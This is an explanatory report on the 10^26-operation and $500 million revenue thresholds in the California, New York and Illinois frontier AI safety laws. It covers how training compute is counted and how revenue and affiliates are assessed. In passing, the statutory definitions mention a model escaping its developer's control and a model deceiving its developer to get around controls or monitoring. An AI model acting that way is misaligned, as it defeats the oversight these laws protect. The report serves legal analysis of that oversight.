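# Compute and Revenue Thresholds for Mandatory AI Safety Frameworks in California and New York

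## What the laws require and the classes of developer they create

California, New York and Illinois each require certain AI developers to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how the developer assesses and manages the risk of its models contributing to a catastrophe. The laws are California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act; New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act); and Illinois's Senate Bill 315 (SB 315), the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act.

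The three laws share two thresholds. The compute threshold is 10^26 operations used to train a model, where an operation is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. The revenue threshold is $500 million in gross revenue over the preceding calendar year. A developer that has crossed the compute threshold must file some basic reports with the state. One that has crossed both must also publish a safety framework and follow it, or face a fine. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), California aimed to cover the largest developers and the models most likely to pose catastrophic risks, while sparing smaller companies. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* estimates that only a handful of companies qualify.

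None of the three laws sets a safety standard that a model must meet before release. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the California approach as a division of labour in which companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check the claims.

### Dates and status

California's SB 53 came first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. California also has two laws on AI auditors, but neither requires developers to be audited. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) concluded in mid-November that SB 53 was still the only California law that mattered.

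New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, which set its threshold in dollars spent on training compute, and then signed a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment repealed the original article and replaced it with a text that follows California's closely, often word for word. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and large developers must register by that date. On 17 November, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act, as reported in EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Nobody has yet published an official list of the companies concerned, and the news blog Bot Mutiny noted that neither the act nor the state's announcement of its registration portal names any. A list should follow, because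 the act directs the responsible office to publish the names of the large developers that have filed.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in early July 2026. It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, when its requirements for incident reports and a basic transparency report begin. The duty to publish a safety framework begins on 1 January 2028, as does a yearly audit by an independent third party, which neither of the other states requires. As of December 2026, only California's framework duty is in force.

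Legislators in Michigan and Massachusetts have proposed similar bills, which CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* counts among the signs of an emerging consensus. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by September 2026, but California, New York and Illinois have planned for one by allowing a state agency to accept an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting in place of its own. Illinois would also allow this for frameworks and audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026).

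### What a safety framework contains

The laws call the required safety framework a "frontier AI framework". SB 53 defines it as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York and Illinois use the same wording.

The requirements depend on the definition of catastrophic risk, which is narrow. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to murder, assault, extortion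 or theft. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage, and a risk does not qualify if it comes from information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model.

A framework must address ten subjects, including the thresholds at which the developer considers a model dangerous, the precautions it takes when a model reaches them, the use of outside assessors, the protection of unreleased model weights (the model's trained numerical parameters), and the risks of using a model inside the company before anyone else has access. The developer chooses the thresholds and the precautions. New York's wording is slightly stricter than California's, because it requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California requires a description of how it "approaches" each one. It is unclear whether officials will treat this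 difference as significant.

A developer must comply with the framework it publishes, so breaking a promise in that framework violates the statute even if no statute required the promise. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and, after any material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. It may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

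### The three classes

These laws define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of its capabilities. They apply only to frontier developers, meaning people or companies that have trained or begun to train such a model. A large frontier developer is one whose gross revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

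| | Outside the law | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line | Not crossed | Crossed | Crossed |
| Revenue line | Irrelevant | Not crossed | Crossed |
| Transparency report | None | Basic facts about each new frontier model | The same, plus summaries of risk assessments |
| Incident reports | None | Within 15 days (California) or 72 hours (New York, Illinois) | The same |
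| Safety framework | None | None | Required (Illinois: from 2028) |
| Maximum fine | None | None | California: $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois: $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one |

The basic transparency report requires only information that most companies would put on a product page anyway: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

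Incident reports cover four kinds of serious event. The first two are death or bodily injury after a loss of control over a model, and death or bodily injury after someone has stolen, altered or gained unauthorized access to its weights. The third is any harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. In all three states, the developer has 24 hours to alert a suitable authority when people are in imminent danger. The reports are exempt from public-records laws.

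Large frontier developers also have duties not listed in the table. They must send the state a summary of any assessment of risk from internal use, normally every three months. New York and Illinois also require them to file a disclosure statement about their ownership and contacts and to pay a share of the cost of administering the law. The penalty is $1,000 for each day without a valid filing. California does not require developers to register.

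As the last row of the table shows, all three penalty clauses apply only to large frontier developers. A frontier developer with $100 million in revenue breaks the law if it releases a model without a transparency report or fails to report an incident, but these acts provide no fine for it. California's whistleblower rules are a partial exception. They forbid frontier developers of any revenue to retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger, and an employee may sue to enforce them. The revenue threshold therefore determines both whether a developer must write a framework and whether the state can fine it under these acts.

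### The questions in order

A company's class depends first on whether its models are foundation models. A model qualifies only if its developer trained it on a broad data set and designed it for generality of output, and it can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. A system that only forecasts the weather does not qualify, no matter how long its developer trained it.

The next test is whether a foundation model was trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original training and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. If a company has no such model and has not begun a training run intended to produce one, it is not a frontier developer, and these laws place no obligations on it. This is true even if the company has $50 billion in sales, because the definition of a large frontier developer begins with the words "a frontier developer".

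A company's status also depends on who trained the model. Companies that only use, host, license or build applications on other people's models are not frontier developers (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). A bank that runs its customer service on another company's frontier model does not need a safety framework, and neither does the cloud company that hosts the model.

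In California and New York, a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run in which it "intends to use" enough computing power to cross the threshold. Illinois's definition omits the reference to intent and covers a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model. This probably has the same effect, though a developer halfway through a run could argue that no frontier model exists yet. California and New York also cover anyone who "has trained" a frontier model, while Illinois uses only the present tense. On a plain reading of "has trained," a company remains a frontier developer even if it withdraws the model and never trains another.

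Revenue matters only for classifying developers that already count as frontier developers. The test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year and includes the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share a common owner with it. A frontier developer can therefore move up or down a class each January without changing its models.

The laws also differ in what connection to the state they require. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies to a frontier model only if some part of its development, deployment or operation takes place in New York. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, so the act covers a company that trains a model in Texas and sells access to a firm in Manhattan. It also seems to cover a company that trains a model in New York and offers it to nobody. California's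 SB 53 has no such clause, so its outer limit depends on the general rules on how far a state's power extends. In the Illinois act, the phrase "in this State" limits the duty to register but does not appear in the sections on frameworks and incident reports. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) nonetheless treats some activity in Illinois as a condition for the whole act. These differences will rarely decide whether a law applies, because developers of frontier models operate them nationwide. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have in effect set a national standard.

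The laws have few exemptions. New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models. A university that sold access to a frontier model would presumably lose the exemption for that activity. New York also exempts Empire AI, a state-backed consortium that provides computing power to researchers. California and Illinois have no university exemption. California's SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a frontier developer and a federal body. New York and Illinois define a "person" to include companies and any other "nongovernmental organization", which implies that those two laws do not cover government agencies training their own models.

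### Covered companies and covered models

The answers to these questions classify the company, but its models can still fall into different classes. Suppose a company had $2 billion in revenue last year and has trained two foundation models, one with 3 × 10^26 operations and one with 4 × 10^25. It is a large frontier developer. Its framework must apply to the bigger model, and it must publish a transparency report when it releases that model. It can release the smaller model without a report, and the framework need not mention it.

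A company registers once, however many models it has. The framework is also a company document, but it "applies to the large frontier developer's frontier models". A transparency report is due for each new frontier model and for each "substantially modified" version of an old one. None of the three laws defines a substantial modification. A large frontier developer has to explain in its framework how it decides whether a change is substantial, so in practice it sets its own test. A smaller frontier developer has no framework in which to set a test, so it has to guess which changes require a new report.

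A developer's duties also depend on whether it releases its model. A company that keeps a frontier model in-house, or shares it only with outside evaluators, has not deployed it and does not have to publish a transparency report. This makes little difference for large frontier developers, because their frameworks and regular risk summaries cover internal use. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold has few duties for an unreleased model beyond reporting incidents.

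The company must likewise report incidents, but only those involving its frontier models. If the smaller model in the example helped someone build a weapon, the company would have no duty to report it. California and Illinois "encourage" frontier developers to report such events anyway, while New York's act does not. Only California's whistleblower rules apply fully to a covered company's smaller models, because they define catastrophic risk by reference to foundation models of any size. A safety employee at a frontier developer who warns the attorney general about a model far below 10^26 operations therefore has the same protection as one who warns about the company's largest model. Illinois's whistleblower rules are limited to frontier models, and New York's act has none.

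## Counting training operations against the 10^26 line

California and New York define total training operations in the same words (AGORA's copy of SB 53; New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). The total must exceed 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". It includes "the original training run" and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model.

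Neither statute prescribes a method for counting training operations. Most models don't require a precise method because their totals are far below 10^26. Difficulties arise for models within a factor of two or three of that threshold, and for models that more than one company has trained.

### Where the number came from

The 10^26 threshold is older than the state laws. President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, until the Commerce Department set its own criteria. California's legislature reused the number in SB 1047, the AI safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. President Donald Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

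According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*, to be covered by the bill a model had to exceed 10^26 training operations and cost more than $100 million to train at market prices for cloud computing. From 2027, a new state office could have replaced the compute figure. Newsom objected in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous.

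SB 53 kept the 10^26 threshold but dropped the cost threshold. An earlier draft also covered some foundation models below 10^26 and let the attorney general change by regulation which developers the law covered. Late amendments removed both provisions, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The European Union's AI Act, which the committee lists among the bill's inspirations, sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25.

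### What the words cover

The 10^26 figure is the total number of operations used in training, regardless of how fast the chips perform them. The abbreviation FLOP can be confusing because engineers also use it for operations per second. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection mistakenly described SB 1047's threshold as 10^26 operations "per second".

The definition covers both "integer or floating-point" operations. Integers are whole numbers, while floating-point numbers have a movable decimal point, so they can be very large or very small. Developers mostly train with floating-point numbers, but they cannot get under the line by switching to integers. Using less precise numbers doesn't lower the count either. A chip can process 8-bit numbers faster than the more precise 16-bit or 32-bit ones, but an 8-bit multiplication is still one operation. The Frontier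 Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, a set of counting principles from an association of leading AI developers, also recommends counting every operation equally regardless of precision.

Chips usually carry out a multiplication and an addition as a single instruction, and counting the pair as one operation or two could change the total by a factor of two. Some measuring tools record one. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from a research group that tracks AI development, counts two, which is also how chipmakers usually state speeds. The statutes contain no rule on this. Counting two is safer, since a multiplication and an addition are two operations in the ordinary sense of the word.

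The second half of the definition makes the count cumulative. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* both read it this way. The total includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a scoring process rewards the good ones. Operations used to answer customers' questions after release do not count, because they do not train anything.

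The words "intends to use" extend the rule to unfinished runs, so a company that plans a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations becomes a frontier developer on the first day of training. The enacted text requires the person to have at least "initiated" the training, although the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes the definition as covering anyone who "plans to train" a frontier model and has access to the necessary computing power.

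The definition deals less well with changes of plan. If a company plans to use 8 × 10^25 operations and decides halfway through to double the run, it presumably becomes a frontier developer when it makes that decision. If it plans to use 1.5 × 10^26 and gives up at 5 × 10^25, it is a frontier developer during the run and probably stops being one afterwards, since it no longer intends to cross the line and never produced a model that did. A strict official could reply that the company did "initiate" the training of a frontier model and that nothing in the definition undoes this.

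### Counting from the model

A developer that knows the size of its model and the amount of training data can estimate the total with one multiplication:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. Tokens are the pieces of text, usually words or parts of words, that the model processes. JAX's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives the factor of 6 by counting the operations per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, the model multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations per parameter. The backward pass then works out how each parameter contributed to the error. It takes four operations per parameter, two to find the correction for the parameter itself and two to carry the error back to the previous layer.

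A model with 300 billion parameters trained on 55.6 trillion tokens comes out just over the line:

6 × (3 × 10^11) × (5.56 × 10^13) ≈ 1.0008 × 10^26

With 55.5 trillion tokens it would fall just short. Since only the product matters, a smaller model can reach the same total on more data:

| Active parameters | Training tokens needed to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|
| 30 billion | 556 trillion |
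| 100 billion | 167 trillion |
| 300 billion | 55.6 trillion |
| 1 trillion | 16.7 trillion |

Repeated data counts each time the model goes through it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which interpret the EU's AI Act and have no force in the United States, give an example of a model with 2.6 billion parameters that went through 61 billion tokens 164 times during training. The Commission therefore puts about 10 trillion tokens into the formula and gets 1.5 × 10^23 operations.

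"Active" parameters matter because many large models are sparse. These models usually have a mixture-of-experts design, which divides many of the parameters into blocks called experts and sends each token through only a few. The idle experts perform no operations, so they add nothing to the statutory count. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains how the group fills its database of AI models, likewise counts only the active experts. Suppose a model has 1.5 trillion parameters, uses 100 billion of them for each token and trains on 50 trillion tokens. The correct estimate is 3 × 10^25 operations, well under the line. Someone who counted all 1.5 trillion parameters would get 4.5 × 10^26 and wrongly conclude that the model was over the line.

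The formula also leaves out operations that increase with the length of text a model processes at once. The European Commission treats these as negligible for large dense models, but a developer that trains heavily on very long documents should count them separately.

The count for reinforcement learning also needs an extra term, because the model generates answers, at two operations per parameter per token, before it trains on them at six. If a model with 300 billion active parameters generates 10 trillion tokens and then trains on all of them, generating them takes 6 × 10^24 operations and training on them takes 1.8 × 10^25. The statutes count "computing for" reinforcement learning, which most naturally includes generating the answers.

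### Counting from the hardware

The other method starts from the machines and needs no knowledge of the model:

operations = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilization

A chip's peak speed is the number of operations it could perform each second under ideal conditions, and utilization is the share of that speed it achieves in practice. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Epoch AI puts typical utilization in large training runs at 30 to 50 percent.

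A company training a model on 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at 40 percent utilization would reach 10^26 operations in roughly 29 days. The European Commission uses a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second for this chip in its own example. At 40 percent utilization, each chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and all of them together perform about 4 × 10^19, so 10^26 operations take about 2.5 million seconds. The run would need about 23 days at 50 percent utilization and about 39 at 30 percent. A company with 20,000 of the chips would need almost five months at 40 percent. At that utilization, crossing the line takes about 70 million chip-hours on this hardware regardless of the number of chips, so the line also works as a rough test of how much a developer can spend.

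The number format affects this formula but not the other one. A chip's peak speed depends on the format, so the estimator has to use the matching speed, as Epoch AI's *AI training compute database* does wherever it knows the format. If a chip runs twice as fast in an 8-bit format as in a 16-bit one, and utilization stays the same, the 29-day run takes about two weeks but uses the same number of operations. An outsider who knows only the number of chips and the dates, and who assumes 16-bit training, will therefore report half the true figure. This mistake is becoming easier to make because 8-bit training is emerging and could be the standard by around 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles*.

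When a developer discloses neither a model's size nor its hardware, Epoch AI sometimes estimates training compute from test scores. It fits a curve relating scores to compute for models whose compute it knows, then uses that curve to estimate the unknown model's compute. It also grades its confidence in every estimate. The best grade means the true value is probably within a factor of three either way, the middle grade a factor of ten, and the lowest a factor of about 31. Even an estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 with the best grade is therefore compatible with anything from 5 × 10^25 to 4.5 × 10^26, and cannot establish that a model is over the line. The database also records fine-tuning compute in a separate column, while the statutory total includes it.

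Developers can count operations much more accurately from their own records, though not perfectly. The European Commission accepts estimates within 30 percent if the developer documents its assumptions. The Frontier Model Forum would allow shortcuts that together change the total by less than 5 percent. The state laws contain no margin of error. A large company that estimated 9 × 10^25 operations would be rash to rely on that figure, since a 30 percent error could put the real total at 1.17 × 10^26.

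California's legislature knew that outsiders would struggle to check the count. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists the factors the department must weigh when it recommends changes to the definitions, including whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it and whether anyone else can verify the answer. The current rule gives developers fairly good advance notice, because they plan their compute budgets before training, but it is poorly suited to outside verification.

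### Fine-tuning another company's model

Suppose one company trains an open-weight model with 2 × 10^26 operations and publishes it. A second company then fine-tunes the model for customer service using 10^23 operations, one two-thousandth as many. Is the second company a frontier developer?

According to Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, a company that fine-tunes another company's model seems to count as a frontier developer under the California statute if the original model was over the 10^26 line. This is because the count includes the original training run, and the definition of a frontier model does not require the same company to have carried it out. Curl gives the example of Airbnb, which makes extensive use of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If Airbnb fine-tuned a Qwen model that was over the line,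 it might technically count as a frontier developer. Airbnb might also be unable to find out whether it did, since Alibaba did not disclose how much compute it used for Qwen.

*More on SB 53*, a newsletter post written shortly before the bill passed, reaches the opposite conclusion based on the definition of a frontier developer. That definition covers a person who started training a model for which "the person" has used, or intends to use, the necessary computing power. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model has itself used only a small share of the computing power behind it. A reader objected that the bill does not exempt fine-tuners and asked why the original run would not count toward their total.

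The objection has some force. The definition of a frontier developer measures the person's computing power against the "technical specifications" of a frontier model, which include the rule that adds in the original run. One could argue that the base model's operations therefore count toward the fine-tuner's total. But this would make the words "the person has used" nearly redundant. It is more natural to count the whole history of a model's training when deciding whether it is a frontier model, but only a company's own operations when deciding whether that company is responsible. The customer-service model would then be a frontier model, but the company that fine-tuned it would not be a frontier developer.

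Other evidence supports the same conclusion. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection understood a frontier developer to be someone with access to enough computing power to reach the 10^26 line, a poor description of a fine-tuner. Davis Wright Tremaine advises organizations that use frontier models to check whether their own training exceeds the line or is meant to. As far as public sources show, no court has decided the question. New York may settle it first because its new AI office can write rules to implement the act, while California's agency has no comparable general power.

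Under this interpretation, a company can become a frontier developer by fine-tuning only if its own share exceeds 10^26 operations. If company A trains a base model with 9 × 10^25 operations and company B adds 2 × 10^25, the result is a frontier model at 1.1 × 10^26, but neither company has used enough compute to be a frontier developer. A firm might deliberately divide a run between two subsidiaries to get this result. The rule on affiliates would not prevent it, because that rule applies to revenue, not compute. New York can address this through its definition of a "person", which includes a "group of persons acting in concert". SB 53's own list of definitions has no such phrase, so California would have to argue that the subsidiaries were really one developer.

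SB 1047 drew this line more clearly. In the version that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed, a fine-tuned covered model counted as a covered model in its own right if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations. According to thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047*, the fine-tuner was responsible if it spent $10 million or more, and the original developer was responsible if the fine-tuner spent less.

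Freshfields explains that in the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider if it uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate that figure, it uses a third of the EU's threshold. If a company used 4 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a base model trained with 2 × 10^26, SB 1047's compute rule would have covered the company, but the EU's rule would not, because a third of the original compute is about 6.7 × 10^25. SB 53 has no intermediate figure of this kind.

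A substantial modification to a model requires a new transparency report, but *More on SB 53* warns that the bill did not specify who must have made the modification, which one sentence in the statute would have settled. This could be a problem for the original developer of an open-weight model, which may never hear of other people's modified versions. The risk is probably small, because the duty arises when a developer deploys the modified version, and a developer does not deploy a version that someone else made and released.

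### Families, updates and abandoned runs

Developers often derive several products from one base model. The 10^26 line applies to each model separately, and a variant's total includes the base model's training but not that of other variants. For example, a developer might train a base model with 8 × 10^25 operations, then use a further 1.5 × 10^25 on each of three variants for chat, coding and research. The developer has performed 1.25 × 10^26 operations in all, but each variant's total is only 9.5 × 10^25, so none is a frontier model. If the base model had exceeded 10^26 operations, every variant would be a frontier model.

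In that case the developer may have to write several transparency reports, depending on whether each variant is new or substantially modified. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers report only on the best variant of each base model in a fixed period, such as six months. Nothing in the state laws permits this. EU practice is more lenient toward the original developer. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), anything that developer later does to a model, including fine-tuning it for a special purpose, is part of the same model's life cycle and never creates a new model.

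Every update adds to a model's total. If the developer gives the coding variant another 10^25 operations of training six months later, the total rises to 1.05 × 10^26 and the variant becomes a frontier model, even though the update was minor compared with the original run. "Any subsequent" fine-tuning has no time limit, and the total never goes down, so a developer can start again from zero only by training a new model from scratch. A planned series of small updates also raises the question of whether the developer intended from the beginning to cross the line eventually. The cautious assumption is that the company becomes a frontier developer at the latest when it starts the update that will take the total over the line.

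Merged models are harder to count. A developer can average the parameters of two variants into a single model with almost no computation. The European Commission adds up the compute used to train the models that were merged. For two of the variants above, counting their common base once, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 operations, which puts the merged model over the line. In California and New York, the outcome depends on whether averaging is one of the "other material modifications" and, if so, whether the training compute of both variants counts. The statutes do not define "material". A product that runs two models side by side, such as a chat model with a separate safety filter, is easier to assess. The Frontier Model Forum counts the two separately unless the developer has trained them together, and the statutory definition supports that because it concerns a single "model".

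Abandoned runs probably do not count. If a developer gives up on a run after 6 × 10^25 operations and starts again from scratch with 7 × 10^25, it has used 1.3 × 10^26 in total, but only the 7 × 10^25 went into the finished model. The Frontier Model Forum leaves out discarded branches for this reason, and the European Commission leaves out experiments that contributed only what researchers learned from them. If the developer instead restarts from a saved copy of the abandoned run, the operations that produced that copy are part of the new model's training. Hardware logs include discarded work, so anyone who counts operations from them has to subtract it.

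An exclusion for repeated calculations could matter more for models near the line. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during training and recalculate them when needed. Both the Frontier Model Forum and the European Commission leave these repeated calculations out because they do not improve the model. The state laws contain no such exception, and the repeated operations are part of the training run. Repeating the whole forward pass would add two operations per parameter per token to the usual six, an increase of a third. A model with 8 × 10^25 operations by the standard formula would then have about 1.07 × 10^26. Most engineers would regard the lower figure as the model's training compute, and a court would probably consider their view, but the wording of the laws favors the higher figure.

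### Data made by another model

Much training data now comes from other models, and generating it also takes computation. Suppose a developer uses a model with 300 billion active parameters to generate 100 trillion tokens and keeps the best tenth to train a new model. At two operations per parameter per token, generating the tokens takes 6 × 10^25 operations, more than half of the 10^26 threshold. Including these operations in the new model's total can change how the law classifies that model.

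The European Commission would count all the compute used to generate synthetic data, including the discarded nine-tenths, because the developer had to generate everything in order to select the best. It makes an exception for publicly accessible synthetic data, which a developer may be unable to distinguish from other public text. This approach builds on the work of the EU's legislators, who listed "synthetic data generation" among the activities that count toward training compute. California's legislators drew on the EU law but listed only the original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, which suggests that generating data in advance doesn't count. Someone could argue that the developer still trained the model "using" that computing power in a broad sense. That argument is weaker than the one for counting reinforcement learning, where the text is generated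 during a stage of training that the statutes name.

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. The European Commission does not count the stronger model's own training toward the smaller model's compute. The state definitions almost certainly exclude it too, because the smaller model is a new model rather than a modification of a "preceding foundation model". Curl objects that a developer could train a large model, distill it, and release a smaller one with similar abilities that the law does not cover, and suggests that California's Department of Technology may need to include the larger model's compute. The department can only recommend such a change to the legislature.

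The loophole is also narrower for a developer that trained the larger model itself with more than 10^26 operations. That developer is already a frontier developer, so only its smaller model is exempt. A developer that distilled somebody else's model can remain exempt from the law entirely.

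## Applying the $500 million revenue test

The enacted text of SB 53, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), states the revenue threshold in one sentence, and New York's amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats it. Most companies could quickly tell from their annual accounts whether they and their affiliates took in more than $500 million last year. Other cases are harder to decide because SB 53 doesn't define "gross revenues" or "control", which the affiliate rule depends on, and New York's matching list of definitions does not seem to define them either.

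### What counts as revenue

Gross revenue ordinarily means what customers pay a company before it subtracts any costs. A company that receives $600 million from customers and spends $3 billion exceeds the $500 million threshold despite losing $2.4 billion. Loans are not revenue, and neither is money from investors, who receive shares rather than a product. A company's valuation, the price investors put on the whole business, is also irrelevant.

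All revenue counts toward the $500 million threshold, from any line of business and any country. Under the state laws, a supermarket chain that trained a frontier model would therefore be a large frontier developer if its grocery revenue exceeded that amount. For a federal law, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has proposed counting only revenue derived from AI, but also covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development (Anthropic, 2026).

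The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which Governor Newsom appointed after vetoing SB 1047, warned that thresholds based on a company's size could bring in established firms from other industries that are "simply exploring the use of AI". Trade groups quoted the warning in a letter that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted in September 2025. The compute threshold largely addresses this concern, because a grocer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is doing more than exploring AI, which can be done with far less compute.

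The missing definition of gross revenue matters more. Suppose a developer sells $560 million of access to its model through a cloud company's online store, and the cloud company keeps 20 percent. The developer's revenue is either $560 million, which is above the threshold, or $448 million, which is below it. Under the usual accounting rules, the answer depends on which company controls the service before the customer receives it. Charities normally record donations as revenue, so a nonprofit laboratory that receives $600 million a year in grants might exceed the threshold without selling anything. Interest might also count. A laboratory with $13 billion in the bank at 4 percent earns $520 million a year in interest, which most companies would list separately from revenue but some tax rules include in gross receipts.

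California's courts would have some reason to choose the broader reading in such cases, because SB 53 contains an instruction to construe it liberally. New York's AI office could settle the matter by writing a rule.

Neither state adjusts the $500 million threshold for inflation, so it will slowly fall in real terms. If prices rise by 3 percent a year, $500 million in ten years will buy what about $370 million buys today. Anthropic's proposal includes an inflation adjustment.

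### Affiliates

A developer must add to its own revenue that of its parent company, subsidiaries and any sister companies with the same owner, even if control runs through intermediaries. The owner can be an individual, because the acts define an affiliate as a "person" and, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, New York's definition of a person includes individuals. If one billionaire controls both an AI laboratory and an airline, the airline's revenue counts toward the laboratory's total.

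The enacted rule stops a large group from avoiding the test by putting its AI work into a subsidiary with no sales. The first version of the revenue condition, from July 2025, would have allowed this because it counted only the revenue of "the person" who trained the model.

It is less clear how much influence amounts to control. An owner with 80 percent of the votes has control, and an investor with 5 percent and no other rights does not. AI companies often use arrangements that fall between these, such as an investor holding 30 percent of the shares, two board seats and a veto over major decisions. Federal securities rules use nearly the same definition of an affiliate, and they define control as the power to direct a company's management and policies through votes, contracts or other means. A court might well adopt that definition of control. The investor's veto would then be open to dispute,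 because it is a power to block decisions, which is not quite the same as directing them.

The acts also contain no rule for sales within a group. Suppose a laboratory earns $200 million, all of it from its parent, and the parent earns $400 million from outside customers. Adding their revenues gives $600 million. Consolidated accounts, which treat the group as one business and leave out internal sales, give $400 million. The word "collectively" seems to fit consolidated accounts better, since the group as a whole took in $400 million, but the argument is not conclusive.

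Timing also makes the test harder to apply when a company changes hands. If a group with $10 billion in revenue buys a small frontier developer in July, "its affiliates" most naturally means the developer's present affiliates. The developer therefore becomes large on the day of the purchase, because of revenue the group earned before owning it. By the same reading, a developer that a group sells in July stops being large on the day of the sale, unless its own revenue or its new owner's keeps it above $500 million.

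### The preceding calendar year

Because the test uses the calendar year, a company whose financial year ends in June has to calculate its calendar-year revenue separately. Start-ups often quote annualized revenue, the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, but this figure has no legal significance. A company that earned $60 million in December can advertise annualized revenue of $720 million even if it earned only $350 million over the year.

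A developer's revenue counts even if it was not a frontier developer in the year it earned the money. A company that had $2 billion in revenue last year becomes a large frontier developer as soon as it begins its first frontier training run.

SB 53 has no grace period either. A company whose revenue exceeded $500 million last year must have a framework from 1 January, before its accountants have finished the annual accounts. A company that expects annual revenue of about $500 million should therefore have a framework ready before it knows whether it exceeded the threshold.

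### Three invented developers

The following three companies have all crossed the compute line, or are about to, and differ only in where their money comes from.

| | Start-up | Funded laboratory | Group-owned laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted revenue, 2025 | $300 million | None | $30 billion |
| Class in 2026 | Frontier developer | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
| Counted revenue, 2026 | $2 billion | None | $30 billion |
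| Class in 2027 | Large frontier developer | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
| Safety framework due | 1 January 2027 | Not while revenue stays at or below the line | First day of the training run |

The start-up earned $300 million in 2025, so throughout 2026 it is an ordinary frontier developer and doesn't need a framework, however fast it grows. If it releases a frontier model in November 2026, it must publish the basic transparency report. California also requires it to report serious incidents, tell its safety staff about their whistleblower rights, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

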